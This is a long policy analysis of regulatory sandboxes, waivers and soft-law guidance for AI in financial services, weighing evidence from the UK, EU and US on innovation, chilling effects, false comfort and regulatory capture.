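The most cited evidence on sandboxes concerns fundraising. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, examines firms in the FCA's scheme. After entering, firms raised about 15 percent more capital than firms that did not enter, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 percent. The effect was larger for small and young firms, which fits the explanation that investors know little about such firms and learn something from the FCA's willingness to work with them.

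The FCA picks firms that are innovative and ready to test, and investors like those firms too, so some of them would have raised more money even without the sandbox. To address this selection problem, the researchers matched sandbox firms with similar firms that never entered, which removes observable differences such as age and size. They also compared firms from earlier rounds with firms from later ones, which is the better test because every firm in it eventually passed the FCA's selection. The result held in both comparisons.

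Neither method can fully remove the effect of timing. A company that expects to seek investors in the spring has a good reason to apply to the sandbox the previous autumn, and the data would then show investment following entry whether or not the sandbox helped. I find it plausible that the sandbox caused part of the 15 percent, but the figure measures what investors thought of the firms, not whether customers were better off.

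The FCA's own figures are less informative. Its preliminary research found that about 71 percent of past sandbox participants were still active in September 2026, while roughly four in ten new British businesses survive five years. But the sandbox group mixes firms that entered ten years ago with recent entrants, includes some established companies, and counts a firm as active even if it has dropped the product it tested. The FCA says it is now looking at whether the original products survived.

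The FCA's 2017 report found that around a third of the firms that tested in the first round changed their business model significantly before launching more widely. This is the closest thing to evidence that sandboxes change what firms build, but the FCA runs the scheme, and start-ups often change direction without any regulator's involvement.

Evidence on consumers is even scarcer. Utah's supreme court has run a sandbox for unconventional legal services since 2020. It requires participants to report complaints, which have been rare compared with the number of services sold. But complaints only capture harm that customers notice, and a borrower turned down by a flawed credit model would probably never know there was anything to complain about.

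### The European Union makes sandboxes compulsory

The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other countries, originally by 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU gave final approval in June to amendments that moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 and provided for an EU-level sandbox run by the Commission's AI Office.

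The Act gives participants more than the FCA does. National authorities must decide on an application within three months, and small firms generally take part free of charge. If a firm keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fines for breaking the Act during the test, though it remains liable for any damage it causes. At the end, it can ask for an exit report. The bodies that later check the product must take this report into account favourably, which shortens a procedure the firm has to go through anyway. Few other sandboxes offer anything similar.

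The Act's strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include credit scoring of individuals. The amendments postponed these duties too, to 2 December 2027 for systems like our lender's. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to answer, a lender that applied at once would hear back in early November 2027. A six-month test would then end in spring 2028, after the duties had begun. Firms in countries that start early will have a much better chance of finishing in time. Spain, for example, chose twelve high-risk systems for a pilot in April 2025.

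On 4 December 2026 the Council went further and issued a recommendation on sandboxes in all fields, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The Council asks member states to set clear conditions on who can enter, who pays for harm, how to protect confidential information and how a product reaches the market after testing. It also asks for procedures to stop tests that fail or could hurt people, and for guidance on collecting and evaluating results. Countries can agree to run tests across their borders, which could spare a lender from repeating the same experiment in several countries.

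The recommendation is not binding. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, still sees the Commission's September proposal for it as a quiet way of simplifying regulation from the bottom up, not just an exercise in coordination. That would depend on whether national authorities evaluate their tests and share the results, which the recommendation cannot require. The Commission prepared no impact assessment for the proposal, according to the Dutch government's summary in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026).

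### American schemes that exist

The main federal precedent is the CFPB's compliance assistance sandbox. An approval differs from a waiver because the bureau concludes that the described parts of a product comply with the law. The firm then has a safe harbour under one or more of three statutes, which cover lending disclosures, credit discrimination and electronic payments.

The CFPB opened the scheme in 2019, then dropped and revived it along with its no-action letters. Its *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* cites Payactiv, the wage-advance company, as one of the reasons for ending the first version. The bureau had found evidence that Payactiv's marketing presented the approval as an endorsement of its product. In June 2022 the bureau told Payactiv that it was considering ending the approval, and the company asked for it to be terminated.

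The 2025 version has largely the same conditions as the no-action letter policy of the same month. Firms may not advertise an approval, and they must report data such as default rates and patterns in complaints. The bureau will not approve a product for one firm alone, to avoid giving it a head start. That condition is in tension with the requirement that the product meet a need nobody else is meeting, because a lender with a truly novel model would have to wait for a competitor to apply.

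As with an advisory opinion, our lender would do best to seek approval for its method of choosing the reasons on adverse action notices, because that method can stay the same when the model changes.

#### Utah and Texas

In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can sign agreements relaxing state rules for a company while it tests an AI product. The office can exempt the company from a rule, cap its penalties or give it time to correct a violation. An agreement runs for a year and can be extended. One of the first agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app for teenagers, and mainly gave the company time to fix problems before the state would penalise it.

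The agreement with Doctronic, announced in January 2026, went much further. The company's software can renew about 190 common prescriptions, excluding controlled substances, without a doctor's signature on each one. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and the software then works alone.

The check on 250 renewals is sensible, but it can miss uncommon errors. If doctors find no mistakes in 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/250, or 1.2 percent (a standard approximation at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 mistakes. Doctronic had also given the state its own results, in which its software matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases, but an urgent care visit is a different task from renewing a prescription. There is still little public evidence on what has happened to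 patients.

Texas opened its sandbox in January 2026 under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months. During that time, the state may not punish the company for breaking a rule the state has waived. The Act's own prohibitions, such as the ban on AI designed to encourage self-harm, stay in force. Participants report every quarter, and the state's technology department must report to the legislature every year. The sandbox appears to have no published results so far.

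Neither state can waive federal law. Our lender could ask Utah for relief from a state disclosure rule, but the federal duty to explain why it refused a loan would still apply.

### Two proposals to waive federal rules

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, but it has not become law. The bill would let any company that develops or uses AI ask the White House's science and technology office for a waiver from federal regulations. The agency responsible for the regulation would have 90 days to respond, and if it did not respond, the office would presume that it had no objection. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total. The office would also tell Congress each year which rules it thought should change. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism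 for broad federal deregulation.

The other proposal is limited to finance and has come closer to passing. Lawmakers from both parties introduced it in July 2025 as the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, and it later became a clause in the CLARITY Act, a large bill on cryptocurrency. Each federal financial regulator would open an *AI Innovation Lab*. According to Banking Exchange's *Lawmakers Push Bill to Let Banks Experiment with AI*, a bank or other regulated firm would submit an AI test project, list the rules it wanted waived or changed, and propose another way to meet the purpose of those rules. If the agency approved, it could enforce only the alternative.

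This would matter more to our lender than any instrument described so far. The lender could ask, for example, to replace the specific reasons on its adverse action notices with a short summary generated by the model. The applicant who was denied a card because of her gambling payments might then never learn that they were the reason.

The CLARITY Act contains a second sandbox. Croke Fairchild's *The Agent Economy in CLARITY* (2026) reports that the SEC and CFTC would run it jointly and that the bill's definition of an innovative activity explicitly includes AI.

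#### The dispute over waivers

The sharpest criticism of the labs comes from *Sandbox or Quicksand* (Woodall, 2026), written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform. An agency would have to approve a project if it was "more likely than not" to meet the bill's standards. Taken literally, an agency that was 51 percent sure of each of 100 projects would have to approve them all, and could expect 49 to fail to meet the standards. The bill sets no maximum length for a project. It also does not mention fair lending law, so a credit model could win approval without any commitment to test for gaps between groups.

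Woodall also worries that a project would be hard to stop. The House version would let an agency issue its own order only to prevent "unmitigable or irreparable" harm, and the Senate version would not give agencies this power at all. Otherwise, the agency would have to ask a court to stop the project and, if the concern is harm to consumers, show an "immediate danger". By contrast, the FCA's case officer can end a test when the firm breaches the plan.

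The ACLU (2026) adds that firms could make lending and housing decisions without telling people why, or without considering discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) makes a similar case about privacy and financial security. The 78 organisations that signed the opposing letter in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to Congress* (2026) accepted that AI in finance could benefit consumers as well as companies.

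Supporters' first argument is that regulators know too little about AI. French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, argued that AI "will touch every part of our lives", so agencies must understand it, and that they will learn by letting the firms they oversee experiment. The House Financial Services Committee's *Chairman Hill Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Promote Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* lists four Democrats among the bill's eight sponsors. Supporters can also point out that a waiver comes with a substitute for the waived rule, and that the bill preserves agencies' power to act against fraud, market manipulation and unsafe practices. Some rules fit AI badly, and a regulator that never lets anyone try an alternative will not find out which ones.

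Woodall goes too far in arguing that regulators could not impose the limits they need, because the brief also quotes wording that lets them attach "any other limitations or conditions" to an approval. A regulator could use that wording to cap the number of customers and require tests for discrimination, but nothing in the bill requires it to, and an understaffed regulator may not have time. According to congress.wiki's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act*, the House bill approves an application automatically if the agency misses a second deadline. In 2022 the CFPB ran out of time to review Upstart's new variables, and Upstart gave up its letter. Under automatic approval, the same staff shortage would have led to approval.

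The British scheme examined in the funding study caps customer numbers and leaves nearly all of the law in place. Its success, which supporters of waivers sometimes cite, is therefore very weak evidence of what would happen if an agency removed the law.

#### Where the clause stands

On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing the CLARITY Act, short of the 60 votes needed (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The bill expires on 3 January 2027 if the Senate does not pass it, according to *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026), and Democrats will then control both chambers. Passage before that date is possible but unlikely, according to a market research report described in *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu, 2026).

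The vote was about cryptocurrency, so it is weak evidence about support for the AI labs. Every Democratic senator voted against the bill, including Andy Kim and Martin Heinrich, who had sponsored the separate proposal on the labs. That proposal could return in the next Congress, perhaps with a firmer stop power and a duty to test for discrimination, which would address much of the criticism.

### How often lessons reach guidance or rules

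Regulators usually justify sandboxes partly by what they will learn, but no agency appears to track how often regulators write those lessons down for others. The few clear cases come from schemes designed from the start to produce a document.

Among AI sandboxes, Spain's has the best record. Its pilot with twelve companies produced sixteen published guides on complying with the AI Act, covering subjects such as risk management, data and human oversight. Companies that never applied can use them too. Utah's AI office first studied mental health chatbots, and its work informed a 2025 state law that requires such chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what they do with users' data. That work drew on consultations with experts and companies as well as on tests.

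In 2026, the FCA ran a sandbox group for companies that planned to issue *stablecoins*, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency. It wanted to see how its proposed requirements would work in practice before it settled the policy. In October it opened applications for a similar group on climate risk. The FCA can learn more easily from such a group than from a series of unrelated start-ups, because it knows beforehand which question it wants answered.

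The American record is poorer. The CFPB published one set of results from its nearly five years with Upstart and never turned them into guidance on how to test a credit model. Confidentiality is part of the reason. Firms join on the understanding that competitors will not read about their models, and it is hard to publish a lesson from a single firm without identifying it. Testing several firms on the same question makes it easier to publish what was learned without identifying any of them.

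Several firms are taking part in the FCA's AI Live Testing, but the FCA has no draft AI rule for them to try out. It is therefore more likely to publish what it learns from NatWest or Monzo as examples of good and poor practice, which other banks will read as carefully as American banks read supervisory guidance.

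## Evidence on whether guidance changes or chills AI development

In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), drawing partly on AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. Their effect on what banks build will be hard to establish. Guidance has an effect if a firm designs, tests or deploys a system differently than it would have without the guidance. If our lender reads a bulletin about gaps between groups and starts testing for them a month later, the bulletin may be the reason, but a lawsuit against a competitor or a new head of compliance could also explain the change.

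### Four kinds of evidence

A randomised experiment handles this problem best. Researchers show information to randomly chosen managers and withhold it from others, so a clear difference between the groups must come from the information. But agencies don't choose at random who receives real guidance, so an experiment usually records only what managers say they would do.

Before-and-after comparisons come next because they record what firms did. They need a similar group of firms that the guidance did not reach, because AI use has been rising almost everywhere and a simple count would make nearly any guidance seem to have encouraged it.

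Surveys cover many firms but rely on firms' judgments of their own reasons, sometimes given to the regulator that supervises them. Firms' own accounts are the weakest evidence of the size of an effect, since a firm that is suing or lobbying stands to benefit from its answer. They are often the best evidence of how the effect occurs, which is why Parrillo's interviews are valuable.

Much of the evidence on AI is relatively weak. Bias-testing firms alleged in a lawsuit that clients had cut their spending, and Upstart's results come from simulations it ran itself. Hiring vendors adopted the four-fifths rule before the EEOC had written anything about AI, so the agency's AI guidance did not prompt that change. The study of sandbox firms had a proper comparison group, but it measured money raised from investors, not changes in AI development.

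### A small model of chilling

Chilling means giving up a lawful and useful activity for fear of how a regulator will treat it. Suppose a new credit model is worth 10 to our lender, in millions of dollars, and a penalty would cost it 60. The true chance of a penalty is 5 percent, so the lender should expect to gain

10 − 0.05 × 60 = 7

Its lawyers have found nothing official about models of this kind and guess that the chance is 20 percent. They therefore expect a loss:

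10 − 0.20 × 60 = −2

The lender drops a model that it should have launched. It would break even at a risk of 10/60, or about 17 percent, so guidance removes the chilling effect if it brings the lawyers' estimate of the risk below that figure, even if the estimate is still too high. But guidance can also make a firm worry when it didn't before, or reassure one that should have been worried.

| What the guidance does | True risk | Feared risk, before and after | Result the lender expects, before and after | What the lender then does |
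|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cures chilling | 5% | 20%, then 10% | −2, then 4 | Launches a sound model |
| Is too vague to help | 5% | 20%, then 18% | −2, then −0.8 | Still drops a sound model |
| Causes chilling | 5% | 4%, then 20% | 7.6, then −2 | Drops a sound model |
| Deters | 30% | 5%, then 30% | 7, then −8 | Drops a model that may well be unlawful |
| Gives false comfort | 30% | 20%, then 5% | −2, then 7 | Launches a model that may well be unlawful |

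An outside observer can't distinguish the third row from the fourth, because in both a firm reads a document and abandons a model. Telling chilling from deterrence requires knowing the model's true risk, which is one reason the two sides can argue for years about the same cancelled project.

Guidance can also give the lender another option by naming a test. Suppose the test costs 2 and cuts the risk to a quarter. A lender that fears a 20 percent risk now expects 10 − 2 − 0.05 × 60 = 5 from testing and launching, so it does both. A lender that fears only a 4 percent risk expects 7.4 with the test and 7.6 without it, so it skips the test. Some fear is useful in this example because it leads the lender to test, provided the lender knows which test to run.

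The model treats the lender as one person, but in practice a risk officer may have to sign off. Suppose the officer would get a tenth of the credit for a success and half of the blame for a penalty. Even with a correct estimate of the risk, the officer expects a payoff of 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.5 and refuses. Better information would not change that decision, so the lender would have to change how it rewards and blames its staff.

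### The experiment on managers

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) reports the main randomised test of how managers react to information about AI regulation. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version by the same team, gives the details. In August 2019 the researchers recruited people through an online survey company. They removed respondents who weren't managers, worked at firms with fewer than 50 employees, rushed through the survey, or admitted to not paying attention. That left 1,245 of 2,610 respondents, all managers in US healthcare, transport, or retail and wholesale.

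Every manager first read that early adopters of AI were starting to profit from it. The control group then read that executives would need to think about explainability, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of law. The other four groups read about law instead. One read about the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make firms disclose how they build AI systems and what effects the systems have. Another read about the approach of the agency that regulates their industry (the FDA, the highway safety agency or the FTC). The third read that negligence, employment and civil rights law already apply to AI, and the last read about California's new privacy law.

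The managers then gave the number of business processes, from zero to ten, in which they would adopt AI the following year. They also divided a hypothetical AI budget among six uses and rated the importance of five ethical concerns.

| Paragraph the managers read | Change in planned processes (average 3.4) | Change in budget share for AI strategy (average 14.6%) | Concerns that clearly rose |
|---|---|---|---|
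| Proposed general AI law | −0.55 | +3.0 points | Safety |
| The industry's own agency | −0.39, within the range of chance | +2.2 points | Safety, transparency |
| Existing law | −0.62 | +2.7 points | Safety, privacy |
| California privacy law | −0.44 | +0.4 points, within the range of chance | Safety, privacy |

The reminder about existing law had the largest effect, cutting planned adoption by about 18 percent, although it announced nothing new. Technical assistance often gives much the same reminder. The researchers suggest that it made managers cautious because they had not been thinking about their liability and were unsure how the law would apply. This effect belongs in the third row of the chilling table if the managers had been right to feel relaxed, and in the fourth row if they had been wrong.

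The paper also concludes that industry-specific rules deter managers less than a general law does, but the evidence for this is thin. The two estimates differ by 0.17 of a process, while each has a margin of error of about half a process. All four paragraphs may have had much the same effect.

None of the descriptions of regulation that managers read clearly changed their total AI budget. Managers mainly moved money from staff training and software purchases to strategy, and those who read about existing law or privacy also planned to hire more managers. Lee and colleagues describe this as regulation making firms "think". However, planning costs little compared with testing, which the survey did not ask about.

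The effect on ethical concerns looks solid. Four paragraphs and five concerns gave twenty comparisons. One would be expected to be statistically significant by chance at the usual threshold, but seven were, and all twenty estimates were positive. No paragraph clearly raised concern about job losses or bias and discrimination.

Responses also differed by firm size and industry. The fall in planned adoption came mostly from firms with less than $10 million in revenue, which can rarely afford a lawyer to tell them whether a warning applies. Retail managers cut their plans by roughly a quarter after reading any of the paragraphs. Healthcare managers barely reacted to the one about the FDA, even though it described approval before sale, a much heavier burden than anything the FTC imposes. This may be because they already know how to deal with the FDA. Each of these groups had only about a hundred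 managers, so the pattern is weak evidence.

The text closest to soft law, read by transport managers, described an agency that preferred voluntary guidance to new rules. Planned adoption of AI did not fall among the transport managers who read it, but it didn't clearly fall among those who read the other texts either, and fewer than fifty transport managers read each text.

#### How far the experiment applies to real guidance

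The team's Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, acknowledges that the results concern managers' intentions. The managers spent an average of seven minutes on the survey, with no colleagues to consult and no money at stake. In practice, a manager alarmed by a bulletin would probably call a lawyer, who might ease the alarm or add to it.

Some of the answers also look exaggerated. About 77 percent of the managers said their workplace already used machine learning in 2019. More than six years later, 78 percent of American firms reported using AI of any kind, according to a survey of executives that American Action Forum described in 2026. Such exaggeration doesn't bias the comparison between groups, because random assignment spread it evenly among them, but it makes it hard to know what a cut of 0.62 processes would mean in an actual firm.

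The experiment's biggest gap is that its paragraphs told managers that law applied without explaining how to comply with it. Real guidance usually does some of both. The EEOC's 2023 document, for example, warned employers that they could be liable for a vendor's tool and also told them what to ask the vendor. The experiment measured the effect of the warning alone, so it can't show whether a whole document would chill more than it reassures. A count of processes also doesn't show which ones the managers dropped, and applicants may be better off if a firm gives up an untested résumé scanner.

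### Leveraged lending, the nearest case with real behaviour

Outside AI, researchers have studied what banks did after supervisors issued guidance on *leveraged loans*, which go to companies that already carry heavy debt, often to pay for a takeover. In March 2013 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC urged banks to be careful with these loans and said that debt above six times a company's yearly earnings would raise concerns in most industries. The guidance was not binding, and it did not cover investment funds and finance companies that made the same kind of loan. Researchers can therefore compare covered and uncovered lenders before and after it was issued.

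*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the leveraged lending guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies clarified it in November 2014 by answering frequently asked questions. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbank lenders. These lenders didn't apply looser standards than the banks had, but they borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new lending. Some of the risk that supervisors had pushed out of the banks may therefore have returned as loans to the banks' competitors.

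This is much stronger evidence that non-binding guidance changes what firms do than the manager experiment is. It also supports Parrillo's account, since the banks that met their examiners most often reacted most. The delay of about twenty months is harder to interpret. Banks may have waited to see whether the agencies were serious, and examiners may have pressed them around the time of the clarifications in ways outsiders could not observe.

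Clearer guidance did not make banks bolder, contrary to the usual argument for clarity. Clarification lowers the perceived risk for firms on the permitted side of a line and raises it for firms on the other side. In this case, supervisors issued the guidance to reduce risky lending. The fall in lending does not show whether banks also gave up sound loans, which would be a chilling effect.

The migration also makes the effect hard to measure. Suppose banks make 100 leveraged loans a year, other lenders also make 100, and the guidance moves 20 loans from the banks to the others. Banks now make 80 and the others 120. A researcher who used the other lenders to estimate what banks would have done without the guidance would conclude that it cut bank lending by 40 loans, twice the true number, and could miss that the total number of loans hadn't changed. The same three economists warned in *Did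 the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* that policies aimed at the whole banking system are more likely to cause unintended responses.

The same could happen with AI. If a national bank gives up a machine-learning credit model because of an examiner's questions, its rejected applicants may borrow from an online lender that uses a similar model, is funded by the same bank and has no federal examiner. The comparison is limited because anyone with the data can check a leveraged loan's size and debt ratio, whereas AI guidance mostly sets out procedures for firms to follow, and firms seldom reveal which models they abandoned.

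### Complaints of chilling and the adoption figures

If guidance chilled AI generally, as American banks' complaints about SR 11-7 might suggest, supervised firms should be using little AI. The best series of figures on AI use comes from a British survey that the Bank of England and the FCA have run four times.

The share of UK financial firms using AI rose from 58 percent in 2022 to 75 percent in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). It reached 86 percent in the survey published on 26 October 2026, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. Adoption kept growing after the Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles took effect in May 2024.

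The survey is voluntary, as Whittaker notes in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, and a firm with an AI project to describe is more likely to fill it in. About 100 firms completed the whole 2026 questionnaire, so a true rate anywhere from about 79 to 93 percent could easily have produced the reported 86 percent. The series also has no comparison group, so adoption might have grown faster without the guidance.

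A firm counts as a user whether it runs a lending model or lets staff draft emails with a chatbot. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) refers to moving beyond isolated pilots, which suggests that much of this use is shallow. Banks complain mainly about consequential uses such as credit decisions, and a rise in the total number of users is weak evidence about those uses.

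*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives other results from the 2026 survey. Eighty percent of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2 percent gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected to let agents execute trades within a year. Regulation may be chilling adoption, but firms could equally be cautious because a trading agent that goes wrong costs the bank money whatever the regulator thinks, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

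#### What firms say holds them back

In the 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey, firms named data protection as the main regulatory constraint, ahead of rules on resilience, cybersecurity and outside suppliers, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). Most of these constraints are binding law that long predates the current wave of AI, and soft law about AI hardly features. Outside regulation, firms worried most about the safety and robustness of models, and then about finding skilled people. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports similar problems of poor data, old computer systems and scarce talent from a 2026 global survey.

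British firms have also told regulators that they don't want new AI rules. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that challenger banks, global banks and insurers broadly supported the existing approach at roundtables in late 2025. In an April 2026 letter, the PRA wrote that many respondents to its request for views had seen no regulatory barriers to safe AI adoption, although some thought that guidance updated as the technology changed could help. Firms have reasons to be polite to a supervisor, but these consultations also gave them an opportunity to ask for relief.

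The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that participants said cautious risk departments and traditional model validation were slowing deployment. No regulator forbids the systems in question. The delay happens inside the bank, among people whose job is to anticipate what a supervisor will ask. They may behave like the risk officer in the model, who refuses to approve a system even after estimating its risk correctly. If so, a supervisor who only repeats that the rules permit AI will not speed up deployment much. Publishing an example of a validation the supervisor has accepted would help more, because the officer could point to it later.

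Some global figures fit the idea that supervision slows established firms. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 47 percent of financial technology companies had adopted advanced AI, compared with 30 percent of incumbents. But younger companies also have fewer, newer systems, which would produce a gap even without supervision.

The adoption figures make it unlikely that guidance has chilled AI in finance generally. The roundtables and the leveraged lending study make it plausible that guidance still delays or prevents some sound credit and trading models at the most closely supervised banks, but nobody has measured this effect. Any harm would probably fall partly on people who are unaware of it, such as applicants whom a better model would have approved.

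### The worry about false comfort

Critics of soft law often fear the opposite, that a published document makes the public, and sometimes the firm itself, think someone has dealt with a risk. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University collected the broadest evidence on this. They searched for every AI soft-law programme published up to the end of 2019, found 634, and labelled each with up to 107 variables and themes. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, their summary published by Brookings, reports that about 90 percent of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019.

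Only about 30 percent of the programmes, or roughly 190, publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation, even though the researchers counted a committee, an indicator or an internal procedure. The other 440 or so gave guidance on handling AI without publicly mentioning how it would be enforced or implemented.

The figure doesn't transfer directly to agency guidance. The public sector produced only 36 percent of the programmes. Companies, nonprofits and alliances produced the rest, which included many statements of principle. Counting mechanisms in the text also misses outside pressure. SR 11-7 set out no penalties, but banks followed it because examiners asked about it. Conversely, a company's ethics code may describe a committee that never meets. The database records what the documents contain, but the researchers did not check whether anyone changed a product because of them.

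Gutierrez and Marchant regard soft law as useful despite these numbers. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, they write that programmes work better when they have credible indirect enforcement and people see them as legitimate. Their example is stem cell research, where scientists have reason to follow professional guidelines because funders and journals expect them to. Bank examiners similarly give banks a reason to follow guidance, but most firms that build AI have no equivalent.

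Recent research describes AI guidance in more detail but does not measure its effects. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were in binding law, and that almost every body set up to evaluate AI models lacked the power to act on its findings. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared firms that received a particular piece of AI guidance with similar firms that didn't.

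British finance still shows some signs of false comfort. Firms in the 2026 survey obtained 53 percent of their most important AI systems from outside suppliers. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety, 凤凰网 reports. A risk committee can show its supervisor a supplier's assurance, but it may know little more about the system than before.

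The FCA's October 2026 paper offers similar evidence. According to Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, the regulator found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, with governance lagging behind deployment. The paper collects examples but doesn't estimate how common the failings are. Financial services has more supervisors and guidance than almost any other sector, so firms elsewhere are unlikely to be doing better.

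This evidence does not show that guidance caused the weak controls. Without guidance, firms might have asked their suppliers for nothing. Parliament's Treasury Committee said the authorities were doing too little and accused them of a "wait and see" approach, an accusation the Bank's deputy governor rejected in Breeden (2026), *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The FCA could learn more by returning in a year to the firms behind its examples of poor practice and comparing them with similar firms it had not yet examined. If both groups had improved equally, its advice would probably not be the reason.

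## Regulatory capture and unequal access

The FCA drew its examples of good practice partly from firms that had volunteered for its testing schemes. This helped it learn how banks use AI, but those firms stand to gain if the regulator comes to treat their habits as the standard. *Regulatory capture* occurs when an agency's decisions come to serve the interests of the firms it regulates, and soft law can allow this in several ways. An agency may learn about AI mainly from the firms it oversees, or let an applicant's lawyers draft the terms of a letter. Its staff may hope for jobs in industry. Firms it selects may advertise its approval, and a government that wants growth may encourage it to count the firms it has helped.

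Some scholars define capture more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines it as the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". That definition would include a comment letter that persuades an agency because its argument is right.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) notes the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture. Suppose a regulator announces that "purchasing history" is a specific enough reason on an adverse action notice, as lenders had hoped. The lenders may have worn the staff down, but the director may also have held that view for years, or the lenders may have shown that longer explanations confuse applicants. Under a narrower and more useful test, a critic would have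 to show that lenders pressed for the announcement, that the agency would otherwise have decided differently, and that applicants lost by it. Outsiders can seldom show what the agency would otherwise have done.

### Learning about AI from the firms that use it

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, firms know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

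In a letter to ministers, two deputy governors of the Bank of England describe its contacts on AI in unusual detail (Breeden and Woods, 2026). They list a regular survey of firms, a consortium of public and private members, two sessions with chief risk officers and three roundtables with banks and insurers. Most roundtable participants saw no need yet for detailed AI rules or guidance, and most saw no case for a sandbox run by the Bank. The deputy governors mention no roundtables with bank customers or groups that represent them.

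This is good evidence of one-sided contact but weak evidence of capture. The Bank had settled on rules that don't single out AI well before the roundtables, so the firms were endorsing its existing policy. It also plans to add examples of good practice to its model risk principles, although most participants didn't want detailed guidance.

### Letters, lawyers and former staff

Any lender can read a guidance document, but a no-action letter goes only to a firm that applies for one. Suppose an application takes 300 hours of legal work at $500 an hour, or $150,000, and the letter lasts two years. The application would cost $75 per loan for a lender that makes 1,000 loans a year and 15 cents per loan for one that makes 500,000.

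The applicant also describes the product, and that description largely determines what the letter covers. When the CFPB reissued its letter policy in January 2025, it complained of "bait-and-switch negotiation tactics" by firms that had agreed to terms and then materially changed their products. It discussed two firms, Upstart (covered in an earlier section) and the wage-advance company Payactiv. Payactiv gave up its sandbox approval so that it could change its fees "without CFPB review", according to the order quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Earned Wage Access Firm Payactiv Loses CFPB Special Treatment* (2022).

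"Bait-and-switch" overstates the evidence. The bureau did not show that either firm had planned the change when it applied, and both had to give up their protection to make it. The case for unequal access is stronger. The bureau gave no other wage-advance company an approval like Payactiv's, and it said other lenders had models similar to Upstart's.

The firms that benefited were not always large, however. Upstart was a young company when it got its first no-action letter. ICBA, the trade group for community banks, supported both the no-action letter and sandbox policies, saying that they fostered innovation while keeping oversight consistent. The clearest inequality was between the firm that applied and its direct competitors.

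The bureau also worried that former employees would use their relationships to get special treatment for clients, or that the public would suspect this. It named no case, so this is the weakest of its complaints. Movement between agencies and industry is common, and more than half of the non-government people Parrillo interviewed had once worked in an agency. A former official may also do some good by talking a client out of a hopeless application. Comparing the success rates of applications from former staff and from others could help settle the matter, but about ten letters and approvals are too few for that.

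### The agency's name in advertising

Payactiv is also the best-documented example of a firm suggesting that an agency had endorsed it. In December 2020 the CFPB granted it an approval that protected it from liability under the Truth in Lending Act, the federal law on disclosing the cost of credit. In October 2021, 96 organisations and individuals objected to the approval and urged the CFPB to treat wage advances as credit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022). The CFPB was already considering ending the approval because of Payactiv's public statements "wrongly suggesting a CFPB endorsement" when the company notified it on 21 June 2022 that it planned to change its fees. The CFPB ended the approval nine days later.

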